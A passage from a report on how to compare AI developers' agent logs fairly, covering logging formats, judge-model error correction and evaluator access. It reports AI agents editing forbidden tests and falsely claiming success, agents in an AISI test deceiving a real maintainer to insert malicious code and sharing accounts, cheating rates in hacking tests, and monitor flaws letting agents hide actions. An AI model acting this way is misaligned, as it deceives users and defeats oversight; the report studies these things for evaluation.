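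In April 2026 OpenTelemetry still gave the conventions the status "Development", so the field names could change. It also told the makers of existing logging software not to move users to newer names automatically, so software built for version 1.36.0 or earlier keeps writing the old names unless somebody opts in. Two developers could therefore both follow OpenTelemetry and still give the same field different names.

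### The formal standards

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are preparing a logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* (2025). National standards bodies voted on a draft between November 2025 and February 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that it had reached the final-draft stage by June. A related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was then at the earlier enquiry stage, when national bodies comment on a draft.

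ISO and its European counterpart, CEN, have had an agreement since 1991 to avoid developing the same standard twice. Smith explains that the international standard sets out the technical side of logging, and the European one connects it to the EU AI Act, whose Article 12 concerns record-keeping. A company that follows the finished European standard can expect regulators to presume that it meets the matching legal requirements.

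ISO/IEC 24970 describes the logging capabilities an AI system should have and a general model of the information in an event record. It is meant for use alongside a risk management system, so the choice of events will probably depend on what each company thinks could go wrong with its product. prEN 18229-1 covers logging together with transparency and human oversight.

This flexibility makes sense for standards that have to cover medical devices and recruitment software as well as chatbots. It also means two developers could both comply and still have logs that nobody can compare. For example, one might record every tool call its agents make, while the other records only those flagged in its risk assessment.

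### Formats built for research

Researchers who study agents' behaviour need the text that OpenTelemetry leaves out by default. Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute, saves a test's settings, messages, model calls, tool calls and scores. The simpler trajectory format used with Terminal-Bench is a numbered list of steps, each of which can hold the agent's message, reasoning, tool calls and their results. Both formats are for test runs rather than customer traffic.

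AgentTrace is designed to produce similar logs for any Python agent without changes to the agent's code. It wraps the agent's functions and logs one entry when each call starts and another when it ends. Operational entries record these function calls, cognitive entries record prompts, replies and reasoning, and contextual entries record contact with websites, databases and files. Every entry has its own identifier, an exact time and its trace's identifier.

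AgentTrace finds the reasoning by searching the model's output for tags or other markers, so it can't record a chain of thought that the developer hides. It also stores only summaries of a function's inputs and results, which might leave out details such as which date the agent changed in the invoice run. AlSayyad and colleagues call their work the first open standard for structured agent logging. They describe the design but report no trials on real agents, so their claim that it adds little overhead is untested.

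ProcCtrlBench starts from logs that already exist. He, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ProcCtrlBench*, convert benchmark runs from four families of coding agent, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, into a sequence of events with seven parts:

- the type of event
- its text
- the tool call
- the tool's result
- any visible effect outside the agent
- the state of the agent's context
- links to the parent step, branch, unit of work or agent

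He and his colleagues then had two people label each of 200 runs for 11 kinds of defect. They measured agreement using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.77 for needlessly repeated steps but only 0.47 for "weak tools", meaning tools that an agent has but rarely manages to use. Even the rule for repeated steps needed an exception, because running the same test twice is sensible if the agent has edited the code in between. Without this exception, the rule would mark careful agents down, much as the exit-code rule does.

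The table below shows which information has a dedicated place in each format. Other information may still appear in message text, where it is harder for a program to find.

| Format | Chain of thought | Branching between agents | Permissions | Safeguards in force | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | None in the main fields; may appear in optional message text | Parent spans, agent and conversation identifiers | None | None | None |
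| AgentTrace | Yes, if the model's output marks it | Nested spans | None | None | Adds entries without rewriting old ones; checks their layout |
| ProcCtrlBench | None; may appear in the event's text | Parent step, branch and agent | None | None | None |
| Ayyad and colleagues' schema | None | None; a tree becomes a numbered list | None | None | Converter checks entries against the raw log |

The fields most often left empty are among those an auditor needs most. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern across the research, with logs usually recording inputs, results and timing, but less often reasoning or permissions. Software can time a command by monitoring the process, but can't determine whether the agent was allowed to run it unless somebody has attached that information to the action. Some surveyed systems attach it by sending agents' requests through a shared gateway, which records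 who delegated the task and what they authorised.

To work out why an agent acted as it did, an auditor would also want the plans it rejected and the material it looked up. Nobody can recover this information later if the original log omitted it. Watson, a system in the survey, uses a language model to reconstruct an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs. The reconstruction may help with debugging, but it is another model's guess. An auditor who mistook it for the agent's chain of thought could attribute to the agent a motive that it never wrote down.

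The missing safeguards field would make it hard to compare two companies. Suppose neither company's agents ever complete a certain kind of attack. One company's model may have refrained, while a filter stopped the other's at the last step. If the logs record the blocked commands only as failed tool calls, an analyst could easily conclude that both models behaved well.

The branching fields are also limited to connections that the scaffold can detect. If an agent starts a sub-agent in the approved way, the scaffold can record the agent as its parent. But no parent field would have linked the OpenAI agents that met on the improvised message board.

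None of the four formats has a field that would reveal later changes to the log. AgentTrace only adds to its files, but anyone with access to a file could still edit it. Hashes and signatures can expose such edits if the log's keeper adds them before the edits are made.

### One run, two logs

Ayyad and colleagues' converter shows how material gets lost when logs are converted to a common format. OpenHands and Moatless, two of the frameworks they studied, both let an agent edit files. OpenHands logs a run as a flat list of messages, with each tool call before the tool's reply. Moatless logs it as a tree, because its agents can return to an earlier point and try something else.

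In the published example, an edit to a file called `misc.py` appears as a pair of messages in the OpenHands log and as a numbered node in the Moatless log. The common schema records such an edit as a numbered step, with fields for the command, the files it touched, any tests it ran, the size of the edit and the tool's output.

Suppose the scaffold in the invoice example keeps both kinds of log and lets the agent try two fixes. The agent first runs the test, which fails (node 1 of the tree). It changes the code that counts the months (node 2) and runs the test again, which still fails (node 3). It then goes back to node 1, undoing its change, and edits the date in the test file instead (node 4). This time the test passes (node 5). The flat list keeps only the conversation that led to the final answer, so the first attempt appears only in the tree.

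| Part of the run | Flat list | Tree | After conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Leave the tests alone" | In the first message | Stored with the task | Lost |
| Failed attempt to fix the code | Missing | Nodes 2 and 3 | Two ordinary steps from the tree, nothing from the list |
| Return to the starting point | Missing | Node 4's link to node 1 | Lost |
| Edit to the test file | Full text, old and new | Full text, old and new | Command, file name and size of edit |
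| Chain of thought | Before each tool call | In each node | Lost |
| "1 passed" | In the last tool result | In node 5 | Kept |
| "I fixed the bug and all tests pass" | In the last message | Missing | Lost |

The same run has three steps and one edit in one log, and five steps and two edits in the other. The five-step log is also misleading because it lists the abandoned edit as an ordinary step and doesn't show that the agent undid it. A reader would assume that the agent had changed both files and handed both changes to the programmer, when the code was back in its original state.

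Neither version contains the instruction, so neither shows that the agent did anything wrong. The false claim to have fixed the bug is also missing.

Ayyad and colleagues checked their conversion with a program, which confirmed that every action and result in the converted transcripts appeared word for word in the raw logs. This check would detect invented actions or results but not omissions, so they also read 20 transcripts by hand and found no missing steps.

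Their schema works for choosing a small set of tasks that gives nearly the same score as a full benchmark. They didn't need to know what the agent had been told or what it claimed afterwards. Wang and colleagues argue that no log, however detailed, is sufficient for every question, because different questions need different evidence. A format for auditing should therefore be designed around the behaviours that auditors want to count. To count forbidden edits, it would need at least the instruction, the full text of the edit, the link to the previous step and the final reply.

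### Who writes the converter?

Any conversion loses some information, so the raw log has to remain available. Some of the converters that Wang and colleagues reviewed keep the original entries or link each converted entry to its source, so a reader who doubts that an "error" was really an error can check the original. Outsiders can do this only if the developer also shares the raw log or lets someone check it on their behalf.

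Most converters follow fixed rules, so someone has to write new rules whenever a log arrives in an unfamiliar format. A system called FOAP uses a language model for part of this work, which helps it handle changes in event format. But in a prototype test, it succeeded less often as the events became more varied. A model could also interpret the same kind of event differently from one log to the next, and these inconsistencies would be hard to spot in a large collection.

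Wang and colleagues observe that a common format often moves the differences between systems into the converters instead of removing them. If each developer writes its own converter, a company could decide that a blocked command isn't an error, or that an abandoned branch isn't part of the run, and outsiders would see only correctly formatted records. Publishing the converter's code, as Ayyad and colleagues have done, would help, though a developer might object that the code reveals how its internal systems work.

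Developers could find many of these differences by putting the same small set of sample runs through their logging systems before anyone compares real logs. The set might include a polite refusal, a failed test with shortened output, an abandoned branch and a command that a filter blocked. If one company's system recorded two errors and another's recorded none, the companies could agree on what counts as an error before anyone published an error rate.

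## How could two developers' logs be compared fairly?

Even when two developers agree on what counts as an error, comparing their error counts alone can mislead. In late July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that agents in one of its hacking tests had taken action against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of these actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The logs came from AISI's own test runs, so whether this more than eightfold difference shows that Mythos 5 is more dangerous depends on how many runs each model had and how AISI set them up.

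### From a count to a rate

AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, on two simulated networks. The 19 actions came from ten of those runs. Sol took two actions in one run, and Mythos 5 took the other 17 across nine runs.

| Model | Runs | Actions | Runs with an action | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 17 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 2 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

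Runs are a better unit than actions here. AISI traces most of the actions to one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, which tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into approving it. Whoever compiles the list decides whether inventing several people counts as one action or several.

The gap between 21% and 3% is large, but the samples are small. The 95% confidence intervals are about 11% to 35% for Mythos 5 and 0.5% to 15% for Sol. If the runs had been independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. But they weren't independent, because one agent left public messages telling others how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used those accounts. If many of the later runs were Mythos 5's, part of the gap comes from the order in which AISI ran the tests.

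The task also varied, because in a number of runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going outside the permitted scope. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks encourage this sort of behaviour, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Its summary doesn't break down the misconfigured runs by model, so readers can't check whether Mythos 5 had a disproportionate number of them.

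The other five models' clean records are only limited evidence of good behaviour, because these models averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model with a one-in-four chance of misbehaving in each run would still complete nine runs without misbehaving about one time in 13.

The counts show that Mythos 5 repeatedly behaved this way when it had open internet access, no cyber classifiers (the filters that block hacking) and no instruction to leave real people alone. Neither company sells its model in that configuration, so the counts don't show how often Mythos 5 would do this for a customer. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

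Customer logs raise a further problem, because in many runs the model has no opportunity to misbehave. To calculate how often a behaviour occurs, an evaluator has to divide the count by the number of runs in which it could have occurred. For example, an agent can make a forbidden edit to a test only if somebody has forbidden it. If one developer's customers often write "leave the tests alone" and another's rarely do, dividing by all runs would make the second developer look better even if both developers' models disobey that instruction equally often.

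### What has to accompany the logs

The rate of a behaviour in a developer's logs depends on the model and the setting it was used in, so an evaluator can compare two rates fairly only if they know both settings. Each item in the table below rules out a specific mistake in that comparison.

| What to record | The mistake it prevents |
|---|---|
| Model version | Blaming a new model for its predecessor's behaviour |
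| System prompt | Taking an instruction from the deployer for the model's own habit |
| Tools and permissions | Praising a model for not deleting files it had no means of deleting |
| Safeguards on or off | Crediting the model with restraint when a filter stopped it |
| Token budget | Treating agents that had to stop early as better behaved |
| User population | Reading security researchers' deliberate attacks as ordinary use |
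| Selection rule | Treating runs picked for suspicious signs as typical |
| Retention gaps | Counting deleted runs as clean, or leaving them out without saying so |
| Monitor coverage | Counting runs that no monitor examined as clean |
| Judge model and rubric | Mistaking a stricter reader for a worse model |

Researchers at AISI, METR and several other organisations recommend gathering most of the technical items before interpreting any log. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) also includes whether a chatbot's users know they are being recorded. That knowledge probably affects what people ask, which would make a collection like WildChat a poor match for a developer's private traffic.

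The settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Kirgis and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Epoch AI in which changing the scaffold raised leading models' performance on SWE-Bench by as much as 20%. Transluce, a research non-profit, gained 10% on a hacking test just by installing missing Python packages. In another study, hacking agents kept improving as their token limits rose to 50 million. All three findings concern performance, but an agent that can do more, for longer, also has more ways to do harm.

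A fair comparison should also account for whether each model could detect that it was being tested. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark", which researchers discovered only later. A model that detects a test might behave better than it would for a customer, so a comparison between one developer's test logs and another's customer logs would be especially hard to interpret.

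Different retention policies can make one developer's chatbot look worse than another's even when both break the rules equally often. Suppose one company deletes ordinary chats after 30 days but keeps flagged ones for two years, while the other keeps everything for a year. In a sample of six-month-old logs, nearly all of the first company's chats would be violations.

Gaps in monitoring can make a developer's violation rate look too low. If a monitor reads 400,000 of a developer's million runs and finds 40 violations, the rate among the runs it read is 0.01%. Dividing by the full million gives 0.004%, so a developer could lower its reported rate by monitoring fewer runs.

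Cleaning the data can also remove evidence. Dubois and colleagues, in their worked example, discard incomplete runs and check that each model has the same number of samples. Discarding incomplete runs makes sense when looking for faults in a test, but it could distort a comparison of misbehaviour, because a filter that halts an agent in the middle of a forbidden action leaves an incomplete run. The developer with the more active filter would have more of its worst runs left out of the comparison.

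### Deciding what to look for

Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles for analysing logs. The analyst should decide what the analysis is meant to establish, check that the logs contain everything the judgement depends on, write a rubric and test its labels against human labels, and then measure how the labelled behaviour relates to the outcome of the run.

Which mistakes matter depends on the purpose of the analysis. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases. People can easily weed out false alarms by reading the flagged cases, so the analyst should concentrate on not missing real ones. Comparing two developers' rates needs more care, because both false alarms and missed cases distort the comparison.

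The rubric turns a vague question into specific conditions. In the airline test, Kirgis and colleagues wanted to know how often customers talk an agent into breaking the rules. Their judge model could record a case only if the written policy clearly forbade the outcome, the customer pressed for it, and the agent then provided it. Cases where the agent cancelled the wrong booking by mistake, or broke a rule before anyone had pressed it, didn't count, because including them would make an error-prone model look easy to persuade.

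Simple keyword searches are a poor way to compare two developers' logs. To find agents that had refused parts of a hacking test, Dubois and colleagues began by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few cases, but the models worded their refusals differently, especially across generations. If used to compare two developers, such a search could reflect how often each company's model apologises rather than how often it refuses.

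The fourth principle is to avoid reading too much into a label. If agents cheat mostly in runs they fail, the cheating has done little to inflate their scores. To estimate how much a behaviour changes the chance of success, Kirgis and colleagues suggest comparing success rates with and without it, controlling for the task and the model. They advise against causal claims without an experiment.

They also consider the objection to the whole approach that evaluators turn to logs because automatic grading is unreliable, but then give the logs to another automatic grader with a complicated rubric. Somebody has to check that grader, perhaps with another one. Reading million-token transcripts with the best models is also expensive, and the money might be better spent on more tests.

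They reply that looking for one behaviour in a finished transcript is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps, so a model that performs poorly as an agent can still judge transcripts competently. The judge also needs to read the logs only a few times. They claim that this yields useful evidence at a reasonable cost, not that it solves the problem of evaluation.

Of the 50 tasks in the airline test, 25 were faulty. Nine had answers that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Kirgis and colleagues then compared their manual review with two judge models and with an earlier review by a team at Amazon.

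| Reviewer | Faulty tasks found (of 25) | Sound tasks wrongly flagged (of 25) | Agreement with manual review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 9 | 40 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 23 | 12 | 36 of 50 |
| Amazon team | 20 | 4 | 41 of 50 |

Sonnet 4.5's labels matched the manual review almost as often as the Amazon team's did, which supports the reply. But using GPT-5 alone would have produced a count of 35 faulty tasks instead of 25. The AI judges are good for listing tasks for people to check, but far less reliable for measuring rates directly. METR's AI readers at OpenAI erred in the other direction and missed several falsified tool results. The two human reviews also disagreed on nine tasks, so the labels used to grade the judges are open to dispute too.

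### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

An evaluator who knows a judge model's sensitivity and specificity can correct the measured rate of misbehaviour for the judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of runs with misbehaviour that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of runs without it that the judge leaves unflagged.

The flagged runs are a mixture of guilty runs that the judge caught and innocent ones that it flagged by mistake:

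flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to judge models and shows that the uncorrected figure is too high when the behaviour is rare and too low when it is common.

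In an invented example, developers A and B each have a million coding runs in which the user forbade edits to the tests. Each uses its own judge. Both judges have a sensitivity of 0.80, but A's has a specificity of 0.999 and B's 0.995.

| Invented example | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a forbidden edit | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Guilty runs flagged | 800 | 800 |
| Innocent runs flagged | 999 | 4,995 |
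| Flagged rate | 0.18% | 0.58% |
| Corrected rate | 0.10% | 0.10% |

For A, the calculation is (0.0018 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.0008 / 0.799. For B, it is 0.0008 / 0.795. Both come to about 0.10%. Comparing the flagged rates alone would make B's agent look three times as bad, when the difference comes entirely from how often each judge flags innocent runs.

This correction requires a very precise estimate of specificity. If B's true specificity were 0.995 but its evaluator estimated 0.994, the corrected rate would be about −0.03%, which is impossible. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports this problem in a study that used a judge to check whether recommended films were in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate was based on only three human-labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. The people who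 labelled the examples could also see the judge's verdict, which tends to bias their answers towards it.

Lee and colleagues give a formula for the margin of error that allows for uncertainty in both the judged runs and the human labels. When the behaviour is rare and the judged runs are plentiful, almost all of the uncertainty comes from specificity, and the 95% margin is roughly:

1.96 × √(specificity × (1 − specificity) / innocent runs labelled) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

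With 10,000 labelled innocent runs, developer B's rate would be 0.10% plus or minus 0.17 percentage points, which is too imprecise to be useful. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 points would take about 120,000 labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, where the judge has ordinary accuracy, about 200 labels are enough for an interval ten percentage points wide.

It takes less work to have people read a random sample of the flagged runs. Of B's 5,795 flagged runs, 800 are genuine, or about 14%. If people read 500 of them and find 69 genuine cases, the evaluator can multiply B's flag rate of 0.58% by the sample's 13.8% and divide by the sensitivity of 0.80. This again gives 0.10%, with a margin of about 0.02 percentage points if the sensitivity is right.

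Sensitivity is harder to measure because it depends on the cases the judge missed. In the example, the judge missed 200 of the more than 994,000 runs it left unflagged, or about one in 5,000. An evaluator could plant runs known to contain forbidden edits and count how many the judge finds, though planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones.

A reassuring result means almost nothing if the judge's sensitivity is very low. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge that monitored agents handling customers' transactions and caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, so the correction could not produce a useful estimate of the true rate there. As a rough illustration, the paper calculates that such a judge would report a defect rate of 10% when the true rate was between 29% and 56%.

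The choice of judge model can also change the measured failure rate. In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four judge models the same 29 failed runs from a simulated shop. The weakest judge detected a problem in 21 of them and the best in 26. The sample is small, but a gap that size would make one developer's failure rate look nearly a quarter higher than another's even if only the judge differed.

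The runs used to measure the judge's errors should be chosen in the same way as the runs being compared. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) explains why for online content. If the riskiest items are also the hardest to judge, error rates measured on a convenient set of examples will be wrong for the real sample, and so will any correction based on them.

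### When the judge treats two models differently

Measuring a judge's errors once and using the result for every developer would save money, but the result may not apply to all of them. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the labelled examples come from a different source, provided that the judge's mistakes depend only on whether the answer was right or wrong. That condition could easily fail between developers. An agent that writes "I'll change the expected date" in its chain of thought is easier to catch than one that makes the same edit without comment, or one whose developer hides its reasoning.

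Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when it does fail. He had judge models mark answers by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where the right answers are known. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The results with Mistral Large as the judge were:

| Method | Gemma 3's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
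|---|---|---|
| Judge's marks, uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Corrected with one set of error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Corrected with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, with separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction was worse than no correction because it put the weaker model far ahead, with an interval that made the result look certain. This happened because the formula divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one (Youden's J), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that guesses. J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. Dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the numerator, including the error from assuming that the judge treats both models alike.

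PPI++ is more robust because it starts from human labels. It averages the labels on a sample of each model's answers, then adjusts that average by the difference between the judge's average marks on the full set and on the sample. The adjustment is smaller when the judge is worse. In biology, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead by a factor of three. For behaviour that occurs once in a thousand runs, it would need a very large labelled sample, since a few hundred runs would probably contain no cases.

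A judge that seems to treat both models alike can still produce a misleading comparison when their scores are close. On the mathematics questions, the models were nearly tied and the intervals for the difference in J included zero, but the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points.

The same thing could happen to developers A and B, although this case involved biology questions, which are very different from forbidden edits, and its judges were poor. If B's judge had a sensitivity of 0.40 instead of 0.80, B's flagged rate of 0.58% would correspond to a true rate of about 0.20%, double A's.

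Fiedler recommends labelling a separate sample for each model where possible, and publishing the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each sample, with confidence intervals. If these differ a lot between models, the evaluator should make a weaker claim rather than look for the method that gives the most favourable result. Labelling the samples would require someone to read transcripts from every developer in the comparison and apply the same rubric to all of them.

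### Adjusting for different uses

Even perfect judges wouldn't make the overall rates comparable, because customers use different developers' models for different things. In another invented example, developer C's and developer D's models both misbehave in 0.02% of short chats and 0.5% of long agent runs. C is mainly a chat company and D sells more agents, so D's overall rate is higher even though the models behave identically.

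| Invented example | Short chats | Long agent runs | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer C | 90% of runs | 10% of runs | 0.068% |
| Developer D | 50% of runs | 50% of runs | 0.26% |

C's overall rate is 0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.068%, and D's is 0.5 × 0.02% + 0.5 × 0.5% = 0.26%. D looks almost four times as bad, although the two have the same rate on each kind of work. If D cut its rates to 0.015% and 0.4%, it would do better than C on both kinds of work but still look three times as bad overall.

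Statisticians account for differences in the mix of use by standardising, which means applying each developer's rates to the same mix. With 70% chats and 30% agent runs, C and D both have a standardised rate of 0.164%. Demographers do the same when they compare death rates between a country with many old people and one with few.

However, which developer looks better can depend on the mix chosen. Suppose a third developer has rates of 0.05% in chats and 0.3% in agent runs. It does slightly worse than C on a 90/10 mix (0.075% against 0.068%) but better on a 50/50 mix (0.175% against 0.26%). Developers should therefore publish a separate rate for each kind of use, so that a bank that only wants a coding agent can ignore the chat rates.

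Two groups are probably too few, because programming differs from customer service, and an agent that can spend money differs from one that can only read files. But with more groups, each contains fewer cases. At a rate of 0.02%, a group of 100,000 chats would contain about 20 violations, and chance could easily move that number by nine in either direction.

The developers also have to agree on where one run ends and the next begins. If one company counts a job that an agent resumes the next morning as one run and another counts it as two, the second company's rate per run will be lower for the same behaviour. Standardising can't produce a rate for long agent runs if a developer has none.

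A controlled test avoids much of this by giving every model the same kind of work. AISI did this in a separate study of cheating in hacking tests, where agents have to find a hidden flag by a permitted route. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives these rates:

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
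| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

In this study, OpenAI's models did worse than Anthropic's, the reverse of the result in the 122-run incident. The two results don't contradict each other, because Mythos Preview is an earlier model than Mythos 5, and taking a forbidden shortcut inside a simulation is different from deceiving a real maintainer. With 475 runs, GPT-5.4's margin of error is about three percentage points either way, so if the other models had similar numbers of runs, the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance.

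AISI says it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of its knowledge, no cheating went undetected in the results it reports. That makes these cheating rates easier to compare than any that developers could currently calculate from their customer logs. But every run was a hacking exercise designed by AISI, so a software company can't use the rates to predict how often either developer's agent will edit a test that the company's programmers have told it to leave alone.

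## Which access arrangements let outsiders see several developers' records?

AISI could compare several companies' agents because it ran the tests itself. To find out how often agents disobey paying customers, an evaluator would need at least two companies' own logs. The six main ways of using those logs range roughly from reading transcripts inside the company and taking out only the findings to publishing the transcripts for anyone to download.

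| Arrangement | Who selects the logs | Who runs the analysis | What the evaluator can check | Comparison across developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading on the developer's premises | Developer's staff, at the evaluator's request | Evaluator | Single runs in full | Weak, unless the evaluator takes the same rubric to several companies |
| Embedded evaluator | Evaluator, within the systems the contract opens | Evaluator | The logs and the systems that produce them | Possible if one organisation has matching access at several companies |
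| Remote query without download | Evaluator, from what the developer loads | Evaluator, on the developer's machines | Counts, and any passages the system displays | Good if the companies offer the same search |
| Federated query | A shared program, from what the developer feeds it | Developer | Totals, but not the runs behind them | Good if the definitions and logs match |
| Trusted repository | Developer, under agreed deposit rules | Repository or approved evaluators | Every run in the repository | Best, because one judge can read everything |
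| Public release | Developer, or users who volunteer | Anyone | Every published run | Good only if the companies select runs in the same way |

### Working inside the company

Wijk and colleagues read OpenAI's transcripts on its premises, from datasets that its staff had prepared. This arrangement lets an outsider follow a single run closely but makes it hard to compare the results with another company's.

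METR has twice spent three weeks trying to defeat the software that a company uses to monitor its own agents for misbehaviour, according to its *Updates*. It published the exercise at Anthropic in March 2026 and the one at OpenAI, carried out with Redwood Research, in October. Both revealed new weaknesses. At Anthropic, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a researcher playing the part of an AI model disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, which stood in for a model's chain of thought. At OpenAI, the evaluators found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

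Flaws like these could spoil a comparison based on monitor flags, since harmful actions the monitor misses look the same as harmless ones. The two exercises don't show whose monitors are better, because the researcher at Anthropic tested only some of its systems and OpenAI was expanding its system during the test.

OpenAI's terms would also have made a public comparison difficult. Someone accompanied the two researchers on site, and the devices OpenAI issued to them never left the premises. Reuters reported that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose those redactions.

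An embedded evaluator stays longer, often for months, and has its own access to internal systems, so it can look for records the company did not think to offer and learn from engineers what the logging software does not record. Anthropic and OpenAI both began such arrangements in autumn 2026, on quite different terms.

### Sending the question to the logs

With a remote query, the evaluator searches a developer's logs from its own office over a secure connection. It can see the results but can't download the transcripts. This takes less of the developer's staff time than a visit, and an evaluator could run the same search at two companies on the same afternoon. But the developer still decides which logs to load and can see every search, so it would know what the evaluator suspected while the evaluator was still searching.

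The search system could also keep the text hidden and return only conclusions. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) suggest using AI to summarise or analyse information that is too sensitive to share directly. The evaluator would then depend on the AI's conclusions and couldn't check them against the transcripts for mistakes.

In a federated query, the developers run the analysis themselves. Suppose a coordinator wants to know how often coding agents at two invented companies, E and F, edit tests that the user has told them to leave alone. The query could work like this:

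1. The coordinator and the companies agree on the period, on where a run begins and ends, and on what counts as forbidding an edit.
2. Each company converts its logs to a common format and keeps the originals.
3. The coordinator sends both companies the same program, including the judge model and its rubric. Each company tries it on a set of sample transcripts with known answers, which shows whether the program behaves the same way in both places and how many real cases the judge misses.
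4. Each company runs the program on its own logs. People read a random sample of the flagged runs and record how many are genuine.
5. Each company checks the totals for confidential information and sends them to the coordinator. The transcripts stay where they are.
6. The coordinator corrects the totals for the judge's mistakes and calculates the rates.

If the judge catches 80% of real cases at both companies, the coordinator might end up with these figures:

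| Invented example | Company E | Company F |
|---|---|---|
| All coding runs | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Runs where the user forbade test edits | 400,000 | 50,000 |
| Flagged runs | 1,200 | 200 |
| Share of flagged runs that were genuine | 40% | 60% |
| Estimated forbidden edits | 600 | 150 |
| Rate | 0.15% | 0.30% |

For E, the estimate is 1,200 × 0.4 / 0.8, or 600 edits in 400,000 runs. E has four times as many forbidden edits as F, but F's agents are twice as likely to make one when told not to. The coordinator can work this out without seeing any developer's code.

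The fourth step is the weakest because, if each company's own staff read the flagged runs, they decide how many violations their employer has. An outside evaluator could visit both companies and read the samples instead, which would take far less time than searching the logs for violations. The evaluator should also read some unflagged runs and check that each company gave the program all the logs it was meant to get.

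### What medicine does

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already monitors medicines in much this way, using a system called Sentinel to study the safety of drugs after they go on sale. Sentinel's data partners, mainly health insurers and health-care organisations, keep patients' records on their own computers in a common format, with the same tables for prescriptions, diagnoses and so on. A coordinating centre writes a program for each question and sends it to the partners, who run it, review the output and return results, usually as summary tables.

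A case from Sentinel's pilot phase shows why reports of harm need to be compared with the number of users. After the blood thinner dabigatran came on the market in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Reports alone couldn't show whether the drug was worse than warfarin, the older treatment, since doctors may be quicker to report problems with a new drug. In 2012, the FDA checked insurance and administrative data and found that new users of dabigatran did not appear to bleed more often than new users of warfarin. Lists of AI incidents, like those early reports, can't show on their own whether one system is worse than another.

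But Sentinel would be harder to copy for AI than the shared procedure suggests. An insurer didn't make the drug and has little reason to hide its side effects, whereas an AI developer would be running the program on records of its own product. Sentinel also relies on diagnosis and prescription codes that insurers already need to pay bills. These records contain errors, but every partner uses the same set of codes. AI transcripts have no standard code for "edited a forbidden test", so a judge model has to infer from the text whether this happened.

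How the records are divided matters even more. Many insurers have customers who take the same drug, so the FDA can see whether one insurer's results are out of line with the rest. Each AI developer's logs mostly concern its own models. If Anthropic reported half OpenAI's rate of misbehaviour, an evaluator with only the totals couldn't tell whether Claude had behaved better or Anthropic had logged less. A cloud provider that sells several developers' models is closer to an insurer in this respect, but AWS keeps no traffic for some of them, whereas insurers hold claims for years.

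### Putting the logs in one place

A trusted repository would avoid several of these problems by collecting transcripts from all the developers. Its staff or approved researchers could apply the same judge to every transcript, read any that looked odd, and repeat the analysis when somebody found a fault in the rubric. The developers would still choose which transcripts to deposit unless somebody checked their submissions against the original systems.

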